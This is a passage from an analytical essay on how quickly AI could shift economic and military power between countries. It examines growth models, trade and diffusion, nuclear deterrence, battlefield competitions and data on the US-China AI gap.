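where Y0 is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is a constant that is the same for every country. Under this equation the growth rate at any moment is k × Y, so an economy with twice the output grows twice as fast. That makes it even bigger relative to the other, which widens the difference in growth rates again.

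Suppose Avaria and Belmark, the two imaginary states, produce 60 and 40 per cent of total output, and Avaria initially grows by 3 per cent a year. Because Belmark is two-thirds the size of Avaria, it grows by 2 per cent.

| Year | Avaria's growth rate | Belmark's growth rate | Avaria's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 2% | 60% |
| 20 | 7.5% | 3.3% | 69% |
| 30 | 30% | 5% | 86% |
| 33 | 300% | 5.9% | 98% |

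Avaria's output becomes infinite four months later, so the equation can only describe a period before some limit takes hold. Until then, both countries follow the same curve, with Avaria always about 17 years ahead. That lead goes from modest to overwhelming as the doubling time of output falls from 23 years to a few months.

In a footnote, Davidson gives a similar example of a country whose economy is 50 per cent larger than its rival's, which puts it 14 years ahead at 3 per cent growth. If output eventually doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, which makes the leader 128 times as large. That figure is right only if the leader keeps up that pace for the full 14 years. In the table's example, Avaria is only about seven times as large as Belmark when its growth first reaches that pace. It would be 128 times as large only when its output was doubling roughly every month. Davidson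 thinks doubling times of weeks are plausible at the limits of technology.

The assumption that a country's growth depends on its own size is more doubtful. America's larger size does not make it grow faster than Switzerland today, since Swiss firms can buy American machines and use American ideas. The equation describes countries that neither trade nor learn from one another, and Davidson's first three objections all challenge that assumption of isolation.

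### Trade, and the 70 per cent figure

Countries that trade freely grow together as a bloc. With 25 per cent of world output, America could not outgrow the other 75 per cent if the other countries traded among themselves. Davidson answers that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output, and would then not need to trade with the rest.

A bare majority of output would give a bloc little advantage for a long time. A bloc that starts with 51 per cent of output and grows at 3 per cent a year is only 16 months ahead of the other bloc on the same growth curve. Its share reaches 90 per cent only when its output is doubling about every six weeks.

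Davidson argues that the United States could produce more than half of world GDP. He notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and says a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. Multiplying America's 25 per cent share by eight would give an impossible 200 per cent, so he multiplies the odds instead, meaning a country's output divided by everyone else's. America's odds are 1 to 3, and eight times that is 8 to 3, which gives a share of 8/11, or 73 per cent.

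Applied consistently, the method gives a slightly higher figure. Britain's share rose from 1 to 8 per cent, so its odds rose from 1:99 to 8:92, a factor of 8.6. Multiplying America's odds by the same factor would take its share to 74 per cent.

The dates are a bigger problem than the arithmetic, because Davidson's footnote measures Britain's rise from 1500 to 1900, and Britain's share of world output had already reached 5.2 per cent by 1820. Most of the multiplication therefore happened before the railways, over three centuries in which Britain also gained from population growth and overseas trade. Between 1820 and 1870, the ratio of Britain's output to the rest of the world's rose by a factor of only 1.8. The same factor would take the United States from 25 to about 38 per cent of world output, well short of half.

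America's starting share of world output also depends on how output is priced. It is about 25 per cent at market exchange rates but nearer 15 per cent at purchasing power parity. If American output grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, a 15 per cent share would become 59 per cent. Davidson's starting share for China, 20 per cent, is closer to its share at purchasing power parity, so his result for China, two-thirds of world output, is not strictly comparable with his result for America.

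He adds that the United States and its allies already have more than half. His figures for America, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5 per cent. The Council of Economic Advisers gives the EU 14 per cent instead of his 15, which would lower the total to 49.5, so whether the bloc has a majority depends on which estimate is used.

Computing capacity may be a better measure of each country's starting position than output, because the loop runs on machine labour. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a later version of the council's analysis, puts 74 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in the United States. The data cover only a tenth to a fifth of the world total, but the United States could already have a majority on this measure.

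### Self-sufficiency, copying and precedent

No country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips alone require equipment and skills from several countries, including lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson accepts that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. But a leader that produced more than half of world output would still produce more than half, and if its economy was doubling every year, it would recover in about 19 months. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to get better terms.

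This works only if everyone's output falls by about the same proportion. Suppose the leader has 60 per cent of world output and losing its suppliers cuts its output to a third of the previous level, while the rest of the world's output falls only to two-thirds because its members still trade with one another. The leader's share would drop to 43 per cent, and by Davidson's argument it would then fall behind the rest of the world.

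Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection, since other countries can copy each new technology that the leader has to invent. They can buy a robot and take it apart, or train their own AI on the answers of one that the leader sells. OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by publishing a graph of how its performance improved with more computing.

American companies would also have strong reasons to help other countries grow. Machines designed by AI still have to be built, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. Davidson imagines American AI instructing workers in German factories on how to build advanced robots, which then build more robots in Germany. If several AI companies compete for the work, the Germans might keep most of the profit.

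Washington could forbid such sales, but a ban would make America poorer in the short run and the companies would fight it. Davidson therefore thinks one country could outgrow the rest only with a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. He considers this most likely if America and its allies extend their controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian states. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also make such an effort.

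The last objection is that this would set a precedent. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25, and anyone who foresees this might refuse to take part in the first round. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop half its economy from breaking away. The second reply is stronger, because allies who had just seen shared interests collapse under the prospect of domination would have good reason to worry that their own would too.

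Even a successful leader might not stay ahead, because its growth would slow when it reached the limits of technology, while others caught up. Davidson suggests the leader could use its temporary lead to claim resources in space, where nearly all the sun's energy goes unused, and this could make the lead permanent.

### How long it takes to reach half

Ordinary growth rates illustrate how the speed of a shift depends on AI. A country with 25 per cent of world output must triple its output relative to the rest of the world's to reach 50 per cent. This example assumes that the rest of the world grows at 3 per cent a year.

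| The country's growth | Years to reach 50% | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 114 | 0.2 points a year |
| 30% a year | 4.7 | 5.3 points a year |
| 100% a year (doubling) | 1.7 | 15 points a year |

These are shares at constant prices. If AI made the leader's products very cheap, its share at current prices would rise more slowly.

All three cases assume that faster growth does not spread at all, but this is a much bigger assumption in some cases than in others. In the first, other countries must fail to pick up one extra percentage point of growth for 114 years, although patents usually expire after 20. If they do pick it up, the leader never reaches half. In the second, the leader must keep its methods to itself for 4.7 years, somewhat longer than the American nuclear monopoly lasted. In the third, it must do so for 20 months, the median lag for Bostrom's six Cold War technologies.

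Partial copying slows the shift. If the leader grows by 30 per cent a year and diffusion lifts everyone else's growth to 20 per cent, the leader takes nearly 14 years to reach half of total output, instead of 4.7 years without diffusion. If the others instead match the leader's growth after a delay, the leader's share stops rising once they do. It levels off at 35 per cent if the leader grows by 30 per cent a year and the delay is two years, and at 39 per cent if the leader doubles its output every year and the delay is one year.

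### What a few months' lead is worth

A reader commenting on Davidson's essay argued that a lead of only six months could be decisive, because at 100 times today's pace it would equal 50 years of progress. To copy a product, rivals would still have to buy it, take it apart, work out how it was made and retool a factory, and by then the product would be obsolete. Spying would also get harder, because few humans would know the important secrets.

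Davidson replied that the rivals would have AI as well. People copying a technology start with clues that its inventors lacked, so AI should speed up copying at least as much as inventing. The reader answered that the rivals' AI would itself be six months behind, an enormous gap during an intelligence explosion. Davidson conceded that copying might then be too slow. But he expected the explosion in software to slow down eventually, after which other countries would get AI about as good as the leader's. Until then, a company like ASML could refuse poor terms from the leader and wait a few months for a better offer from the runner-up.

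Much of the dispute is therefore about how fast the physical economy can grow before the rivals' AI catches up. The calculation below again starts with the leader's share at 25 per cent and the rest of the world growing at 3 per cent. After six months the others match the leader's growth, so its share stops rising.

| Time for the leader's output to double | Share after a six-month lead |
|---|---|
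| 1 year | 32% |
| 3 months | 57% |
| 1 month | 95% |

A six-month lead would take the leader past half of world output only if its whole economy doubled in less than four months. Davidson estimates that physical capital, such as factories and robots, would take about a year to double just after AGI arrives, though he came to think it could double faster with the AI available at the end of a software explosion. The reader thought the economy could plausibly double fast enough for the leader to become dominant.

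A single company would need even faster growth. Davidson estimates that the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. A company that had somehow acquired $1 trillion of capital, and had nine months before its rivals caught up, would have to double its capital every month to overtake the rest of the world. If its capital doubled once a year, it would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months.

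## Projected shifts through military and technological advantage

A country with a few months' lead in AI would have to double its economy within those months to outgrow the rest of the world. Military power could shift with far less economic change, because armed forces are a small part of an economy and already own most of their equipment. The United States spends about 3 per cent of its GDP on defence. If new software made all its missiles and aircraft twice as effective, American GDP would barely move, because national accounts measure defence by its cost, not its effectiveness.

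AI has already changed how existing forces fight. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran and used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and put together strike plans, none of which required new aircraft. It is hard to say how much AI added, because the United States would have been far stronger than Iran without it.

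Hacking ability has changed especially fast. When RAND first tested whether language models helped people with hacking tasks, the models made no statistically significant difference, and people almost never solved the harder challenges. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that by April 2026 AI had made cyberattacks much more widely available than the models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. But this need not shift relative power between states, because a tool that any novice can use does not favour one over another.

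A lead in AI could also speed up weapons research. Pruet and colleagues give the example of research on undersea sensing becoming ten times faster. By 2040, the science would have reached a stage otherwise expected about 50 years after the last of America's twelve Columbia-class submarines is due to retire. That submarine would not yet have made its first deployment in 2040. An enemy would still have to build the sensors and put them in the sea.

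### What the scenarios assume

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, set the pattern for later scenarios, in which AI automates AI research, the resulting superintelligence speeds up weapons research, and older forces become obsolete within a few years. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years could matter as much as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991, which he attributed to a technological lead of 20 or 30 years. He added that if AI progress became very rapid, "a lead of mere months could be decisive" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025), because a few months might separate AI of roughly human ability from AI well beyond it.

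A lead of two and a half years equals 25 years of ordinary military progress only if progress is ten times faster than usual. For a three-month lead, it has to be a hundred times faster. The progress also has to be in weapons that troops can use, not just in the laboratory. The coalition of 1991, for example, had spent years building its aircraft and training with them.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a faster shift. A fictional American company has AI that programs better than any person by March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. A Chinese rival, which has stolen one of its models, is about two months behind. Officials worry that a six-month lead could leave an opponent blind and defenceless in cyberwarfare. Yet neither of the scenario's two endings includes a successful disarming strike. Both countries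 build up robots and weapons, and their AI systems eventually negotiate a settlement.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, perhaps with next-generation drones or a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys critical infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it would also escape nuclear retaliation, and its rivals would be at its mercy. This might require sensors that can find submarines anywhere in the ocean, a way to locate every mobile missile launcher, or a defence that stops incoming missiles.

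The paper gives no dates for these weapons, but some would clearly take longer than others. A cyberweapon is software, so it could appear suddenly. A transparent ocean needs an enormous number of sensors and a missile shield needs interceptors, so most of the weapons that would upset the nuclear balance are the slowest to build. The exception is AI that finds mobile launchers in satellite images a state already collects.

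Hendrycks and his co-authors also compare a country with a monopoly on superintelligence to the conquistadors who overwhelmed the Aztecs. That conquest took two years, and smallpox and many thousands of local allies helped Cortés.

Jim Mitre and his RAND colleague Joel Predd warn of both wonder weapons and a systemic shift in power. A wonder weapon would emerge suddenly, whereas a systemic shift has no fixed speed and could take as long as industrialisation did.

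#### Anthropic's 2028 scenarios

*2028* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, gives the most specific recent timetable. It describes two possible outcomes of American policy. In the first, the United States tightens its controls on chip exports and stops Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American models. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead, so China cannot match the abilities of models released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, policy stays loose and China is only a few months behind.

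Anthropic put the American lead in May 2026 at several months or more. It expects the lead to grow in the first scenario because China is short of computing power. It cites an estimate that Huawei's chips will provide 4 per cent as much total processing performance as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027.

The weakest part of the timetable is its estimate of how soon armed forces could use a new model in battle. Anthropic writes that a government could field a new ability, such as coordinating drone swarms, in "weeks, not years". This is plausible for a hacking tool, or for an army that already has the drones. But the forecast in Foreign Policy's article is that armed forces will adopt AI agents over the next few years, even for tasks such as logistics and maintenance.

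The time this takes can cancel out a lead. If both sides eventually field the same abilities,

lead in the field = lead in models + rival's fielding time − own fielding time

Suppose American models are 12 months ahead, but the United States takes 24 months to put a new model to military use and China takes six. China will then field each new ability six months before the United States, despite developing it a year later. In Anthropic's second scenario, China similarly makes up for slightly weaker models by adopting them faster, and the balance of power shifts in its favour. This scenario is consistent with fielding in weeks only if the United States is much slower than China to use its own inventions.

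In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how technologies spread, accuses Anthropic of religious dogma and of ignoring contradictory evidence. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies whose access to chips it wants to restrict, which is a reason to check its assumptions, though not to dismiss them.

The table shows how much progress at the usual pace each lead would equal if AI made military technology advance ten or a hundred times faster.

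| Scenario | Lead | Time from new AI to military effect | Worth at 10 times the pace | Worth at 100 times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 1 to 3 years | A few years | 10 to 30 years | 100 to 300 years |
| *AI 2027* | About 2 months | About a year | 1.7 years | 17 years |
| Anthropic, first scenario | 12 to 24 months | Weeks | 10 to 20 years | 100 to 200 years |

At ten times the usual pace of progress, a two-month lead equals 20 months of normal progress, a gap that armed forces often tolerate. At a hundred times the pace, the same lead equals nearly 17 years, almost as large as the lead Aschenbrenner thinks the coalition had in the 1991 Gulf War. None of the three scenarios establishes which of these speeds is realistic for weapons.

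### Why nuclear weapons might still protect the laggard

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that neither wonder weapons nor a systemic shift is likely enough to justify an intensive arms race or a pre-emptive attack. A state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 2 per cent of China's population, 7 per cent of America's and a tiny economy, yet neither country could safely invade it. Before nuclear weapons, a state this small and poor would have been almost helpless without a powerful ally.

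Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side tends to win. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake. If he is right, shares of world GDP or naval tonnage are a poor guide to whether one nuclear power could conquer another, however quickly those shares change.

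AI could overturn this only by enabling a first strike that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons, or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks both are unlikely, because intelligence alone cannot overcome certain limits. If a general chooses between plans by tossing a coin in private, an AI cannot predict the choice. It also cannot predict events that depend on thousands of hidden interactions, because nobody can gather enough information about them. And an attacker cannot test a first strike on the real target beforehand.

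A first strike would have to be extremely reliable to destroy every target. Suppose a state has 100 submarines and mobile launchers in total, and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average five survive, and the chance that none survives is only 0.6 per cent. For a 99 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker needs a 99.99 per cent chance of destroying each one. These figures assume that failures are independent, but a serious flaw in the software that identifies launchers could let many of them survive together.

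Fearon also lists ways a threatened state could respond. It could disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, add decoys, or build missiles that change course unpredictably. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, partly reflects its worries about American missile defence. If a shield stopped missiles, a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities. These measures might restore deterrence, but some would make the world considerably more dangerous.

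He admits that he isn't sure what anyone could do if AI could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. But he objects to a debate in which one side may invent any ability that physics allows, since no policy could guard against every such ability.

#### Conventional war and limited damage

The argument mainly concerns conquest and other threats to a nuclear state's vital interests. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize marginal territory, or help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He expects AI to favour defenders on the whole, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors and more accurate weapons would make them easier to find and hit. Defenders would still need time to adjust.

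Cyberwarfare might discourage attacks, because a commander who suspects that an enemy has penetrated his systems cannot be sure a complex operation will work. That changes if one side can clear its own networks of intruders while disabling the other's. Fearon thinks this ability could greatly help conventional operations, at least in the short run, but doesn't know whether it is realistic.

He also treats even a partly successful first strike as too dangerous to attempt, but not everyone in nuclear policy agrees. Sam Winter-Levy, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, describes two schools of thought in his 80,000 Hours interview with Nikita Lalwani. Most academics think destroying 90 per cent of an enemy's weapons achieves little, because the rest could still devastate the attacker. The American government has long preferred to limit damage, because it sees losing two cities as very different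 from losing 20.

If AI reduced the expected retaliation from 300 weapons to five, the stronger state might be willing to bid more in Fearon's auction. It would still face an appalling loss, and its estimate might be wrong, but its threats would become more credible. AI could therefore shift bargaining power without making a first strike safe.

### If AI outruns the countermeasures

Fearon's countermeasures all take time. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, pointed out that people who expect AI to undermine nuclear deterrence mostly imagine a system that goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. Winter-Levy replied that the critical question is whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than other states adapt. If it does, there is a window of vulnerability.

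Secrecy could make an advantage last longer. Other states would notice a country covering the seabed with sensors or building thousands of interceptors, but they might not notice better software for analysing satellite images.

Suppose Belmark invents a way to find Avaria's launchers, and Avaria needs nine months to protect them once it learns about the invention.

| Belmark can use it after | Avaria learns of it after | Launchers are safe after | Window of vulnerability |
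|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 12 months | 21 months | None |
| 6 months | 12 months | 21 months | 15 months |
| 24 months | 20 months | 29 months | 5 months |

Belmark therefore gets a window if it fields the method quickly or hides it for long enough. Faster invention alone does not create one.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that fielding the system would be slow even if it were invented overnight. A government would have to test it, rewrite its military doctrine, and rehearse thousands of steps without alarming its target. Its leaders would then have to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons, relying on software that nobody had tried against the real target. Leaders know what nuclear war looks like, but they can only guess how bad it would be for a rival to win the AI race.

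Avaria's institutions would be slow too, so this answer is not enough by itself. Winter-Levy and Lalwani give a better one, which is that the attacker has the harder task. It has to find every weapon at the same moment, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. The defender, who has to save only a few, can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers, or drive the real ones faster and at night, none of which requires advanced AI.

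The 80000_Hours interview summary suggests that cyberattack may be the most likely way around these defences. An attack on communications might delay retaliation long enough for the attacker to destroy the launchers. But testing such an attack on a live nuclear network could start a war by accident. Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. The Soviet Union built Dead Hand, a system that could order retaliation, and British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister.

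These precautions carry their own risks. For example, giving junior officers authority to launch makes a government's weapons harder to disable but easier to fire by mistake. Lalwani also concedes that a very fast advance could change the calculation, and thinks governments should prepare for one even if they consider it unlikely.

### Four military competitions

Most wars are fought with conventional forces, which AI might change more than nuclear forces. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND study by Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), divides warfare into four competitions. They set the quantity of weapons against their quality, hiding forces against finding them, command from headquarters against command by local units, and cyberattackers against the defenders of networks. It assesses how each would change once human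 brainpower no longer limits what armed forces can do. The study assumes this condition rather than a date, so it projects the direction of each change but not its timing.

In the competition between quantity and quality, AI favours quantity. The study uses the Lanchester square law, a model of attrition from the First World War:

fighting strength = effectiveness of each aircraft × (number of aircraft)²

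A force's strength grows with the square of its size, because a larger force fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets to deal with. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes a battle between 300 autonomous fighters and 950 cheaper drones. If each fighter is nine times as effective as a drone, the fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000. The drones' strength is 950², or 902,500, so they win with about 300 left.

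The cheaper swarm beats 300 fighters but would lose to 317, so ScienceBlog's claim that the swarm wins every time is overstated.

The stronger argument for quantity is cost. A side with three times as many aircraft can match opponents nine times as effective, because three squared is nine. The study estimates that China's piloted J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the American XQ-58 Valkyrie would, so three robots would cost about a third less than one J-20. At that price ratio, the J-20 would have to be 22 times as effective as the robot to be worth buying. Heitzenrater and colleagues think a nine-to-one advantage, roughly that of Germany's first jet fighter over the American P-51 Mustang, is about the most a side can get against a sophisticated rival.

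The square law assumes that every aircraft can fire at every enemy, which cheap drones cannot do if they lack the range to reach the battle. But if the conclusion holds even roughly, a country with good enough AI and more factories, such as China, might gain more than the country with the best AI.

In the study's assessment, AI does not make the battlefield transparent, because an army could also use it to direct decoys, fake radio traffic and time its movements to avoid satellites. Heitzenrater and colleagues call such systems "fog of war machines". Hendrycks and his co-authors list the same idea among possible superweapons, but it could as easily help a weaker state survive as help a stronger one attack.

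The study's mathematical reason is that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, which means that no known method quickly solves every case. This is weaker than it sounds, because a method could fail on the hardest cases and still be good enough for a particular search. The simpler point that no AI can analyse information it does not have is more convincing. The study is also not fully independent support for Fearon, who relies on the work of Edward Geist, one of its seven authors.

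Heitzenrater and colleagues expect command to change least. They think senior commanders will still set goals and local units will still choose how to reach them, because headquarters and forward units will continue to know different things, however clever both become. They don't expect an AI general to direct everything from headquarters, or swarms to decide everything for themselves.

In cyberwarfare, AI could gradually help the defence. An attacker today needs only one flaw among millions of lines of code, but AI could remove many flaws before anyone uses the software. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, with access to its Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in the whole of 2025. The benefit would reach armed forces more slowly, because they run a lot of old software that is hard to replace. AI security systems are also new targets, and an enemy who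 took one over might gain access to the entire network.

### Capability, fielded forces and political outcomes

A rapid advance in AI can quickly strengthen fielded forces when the hardware already exists. Suppose Belmark has 40 per cent of military power and Avaria has 60, and new software makes all Belmark's weapons 50 per cent more effective. Belmark is now equal to Avaria, and its share has risen to 50 per cent. If installation takes six months, that is a gain of ten points at a rate of 20 points a year. An index that counts weapons, such as MMP, would not change. Belmark would lose the whole gain once Avaria installed equally good software.

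Forces that need new hardware change more slowly, even if AI designs it in a day. Fearon thinks the most important military effect of AGI may come from making an arms industry radically more efficient, which requires governments and companies to settle conflicts over money, jobs and authority. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compares an armed force that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, identifies eight bottlenecks to adopting AI, using autonomous drones as his example.

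Even a country whose forces are ready may not get the political outcome it wants. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, but they have had little success in making it do things it strongly opposes. Winter-Levy also cites the American defeats in Vietnam and Afghanistan, despite an unquestionable technological advantage. Those examples would be less reassuring if robots replaced soldiers, because American casualties were one reason the public turned against the war in Vietnam. Some of the experts whom Pruet and colleagues consulted worry that AI will make war seem free of risk to the side that starts it.

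Political relations can also shift before military forces change. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about a rival's AI, whether or not they are right. A government might make concessions, or attack, because it expects its rival to gain an advantage, even if the rival never does.

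## What could slow an AI-driven shift or spread it across countries

Even if AI advances very quickly, relative power might not shift quickly, for two reasons. AI could take a long time to change economic output or armed forces anywhere. Rivals could also gain from AI at nearly the same pace, so their shares of power would barely change however fast the technology advances.

The two brakes can produce almost the same result. In the table, Avaria again starts with 60 per cent of total output and Belmark with 40, and both would grow by 3 per cent a year without AI.

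| | Avaria's growth | Belmark's growth | Avaria's share after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither brake | 30% | 3% | 83% |
| Delay | 5% | 3% | 62% |
| Levelling | 30% | 28% | 62% |

With delay, people in both countries might hardly notice AI's effect on their incomes. With levelling, both economies more than triple in five years. Avaria gains only two points in both cases, so power can shift quickly between the two countries only if neither delay nor levelling prevents it.

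Even if neither of the two leading countries gained on the other, the rest of the world could still lose ground to both. Suppose the United States and China, with 25 and 17 per cent of world output, both grew by 20 per cent a year while all other countries grew by 3 per cent. After five years, their combined share would rise from 42 to 61 per cent.

### Electric motors and ordinary engineers

Jeffrey Ding makes the most developed historical case for expecting delay in his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that power passes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy, and that the country that invents the technology or dominates the newest industries may gain much less.

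Ding and Allan Dafoe explain in *Engines of Power* (2021) why this takes so long. A general-purpose technology keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and depends on other inventions and changes before it brings much benefit. Factory owners who bought electric motors, for example, at first used them to replace the steam engine and kept the belts and shafts that carried power to every machine. The main productivity gains came only after factories gave each machine its own motor, which often meant rebuilding the plant. Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but according to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. They took about two more decades to reach half.

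Ding's book covers three periods. Between 1780 and 1840 Britain pulled ahead by using iron machinery across many trades, although France had better scientific schools. Between 1870 and 1914 Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain because its manufacturers adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts more widely. Between 1960 and 2000 Japan led in consumer electronics and many kinds of chip. The United States stayed ahead overall, though many Americans had expected Japan to overtake it, and Ding's explanation is that American businesses in general made better use of computers.

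In all three cases, the spread of the technology depended on the supply of ordinary engineers. A few brilliant inventors can create a technology, but adapting it to breweries, railways and insurance offices takes thousands of competent people. Britain trained such people in mechanics' institutes, and American colleges later trained large numbers of mechanical engineers and then programmers.

Ding's theory rests on only three cases, and other causes were at work in each. Before 1914, for example, America's population was growing much faster than Britain's. The theory is better at explaining which country gains than how fast it gains, because its timescale comes from periods when people had to learn every new skill themselves. If AI could do the work of ordinary engineers, the bottleneck Ding identifies would ease first.

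Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that how far a military innovation spreads depends on how much money it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and organisational change, so few navies have mastered them in a century. AI software costs little to copy but may require major changes to use well. Rival forces could therefore get similar software quickly but all be slow to exploit it. Horowitz has also argued that AI developed for civilian markets will spread to rival forces faster than AI developed only for the military.

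### "Over decades"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a fairly normal technology, expect delay to continue. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a talk at the World Bank, Narayanan writes that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades."

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products, and the changes people and organisations make to use those products. A company can release a model worldwide in a day, but a hospital needs longer to reorganise its work around it. Hospitals also have good reason to adopt such tools slowly. The paper gives the example of a tool for predicting sepsis that an American medical-software company sold to hospitals. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already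 prescribed antibiotics, so some of its predictions came after the doctor had spotted the problem.

The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first. It disputes that gradual effects imply continuity with past technologies, and that such continuity would make AI normal. Gradual early effects are indeed weak evidence about what comes later, because a sufficiently capable AI could redesign the factory around it, which an electric motor could not do.

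Narayanan and Kapoor have since published a guide that answers their critics. According to a summary on daily.dev, a site for software developers, they find little middle ground with *AI 2027* because it makes different assumptions from theirs about what causes technological and social change. For the speed of power shifts, the main disagreement is over whether AI that could do most jobs would still have to wait for existing organisations to change. It might not if new firms built around AI replaced the old ones, though new hospitals and power stations would still need permits and buildings.

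### Investment before productivity

Adoption has been quickest in software. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, 47 per cent of developers used AI tools every day, and Alphabet reported in 2026 that AI generated half of Google's new code. Physical work is much further behind. Robots had a success rate of only 12 per cent on real-world tasks, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as summarised by Caixin Global (2026).

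The index also reports productivity gains of 14 to 50 per cent from AI, but gains of that size have not appeared in the national figures. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that American labour productivity grew by roughly 2.5 per cent in the year to early 2026. Over the same period, total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined, grew by only 0.07 per cent after adjusting for how hard firms were working their existing staff and machines.

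The effect on GDP so far is also small. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that data-centre building had raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent including the accompanying stock-market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". If American GDP rises by 0.3 per cent and no other country's does, America's share of world output goes from 25 per cent to 25.06 per cent, a smaller gain than China made in a typical two months of its rise.

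Fortune (2025) reported Furman's calculation that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4 per cent of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but 92 per cent of its growth. The figure covers only a few months, and Furman did not think the economy would have stopped growing without the boom. Much of the equipment is imported, and statisticians count it as American investment but subtract imports when they calculate GDP. This helps explain why Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) find that AI-related spending raised demand much more than GDP in 2025.

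All of this is consistent with delay, but also with the early stage of a faster shift. Heavy investment in a general-purpose technology usually comes before measurable productivity gains (Federal Reserve, 2026). The low figures are therefore strong evidence that AI has not yet shifted economic power, but only weak evidence that it could not do so soon.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

The size of the American lead in AI depends heavily on the test. Stanford's index put Chinese models 2.7 per cent behind American ones in April 2026. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence estimated the gap at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent in October.

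Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), a December article on a Chinese business site, reached the opposite conclusion. On the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65, a gap of 18 points, up from four in January. Part of the increase came from a new version of the index, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and complex, multi-step tasks. But the gap also grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month of the autumn, when the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

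Percentages can make a gap between AI models look smaller than it is. If one model answers 97 per cent of questions correctly and another 94 per cent, the second makes twice as many mistakes. A gap measured in months is easier to interpret because it shows how long a rival has to wait for the same ability.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by a blogger called scaling01, explains that even a lag measured in months depends on the method. Suppose the leader releases a model that scores 100 in January and one that scores 110 in July, and the rival releases one that scores 105 in October. The rival is nine months behind if we count from the January model, and three months behind if we count from the July model. A straight line through the leader's two scores reaches 105 in April, which makes the lag six months.

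The strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives some of the best recent estimates of how far open-weight models trail the top closed models in hacking.

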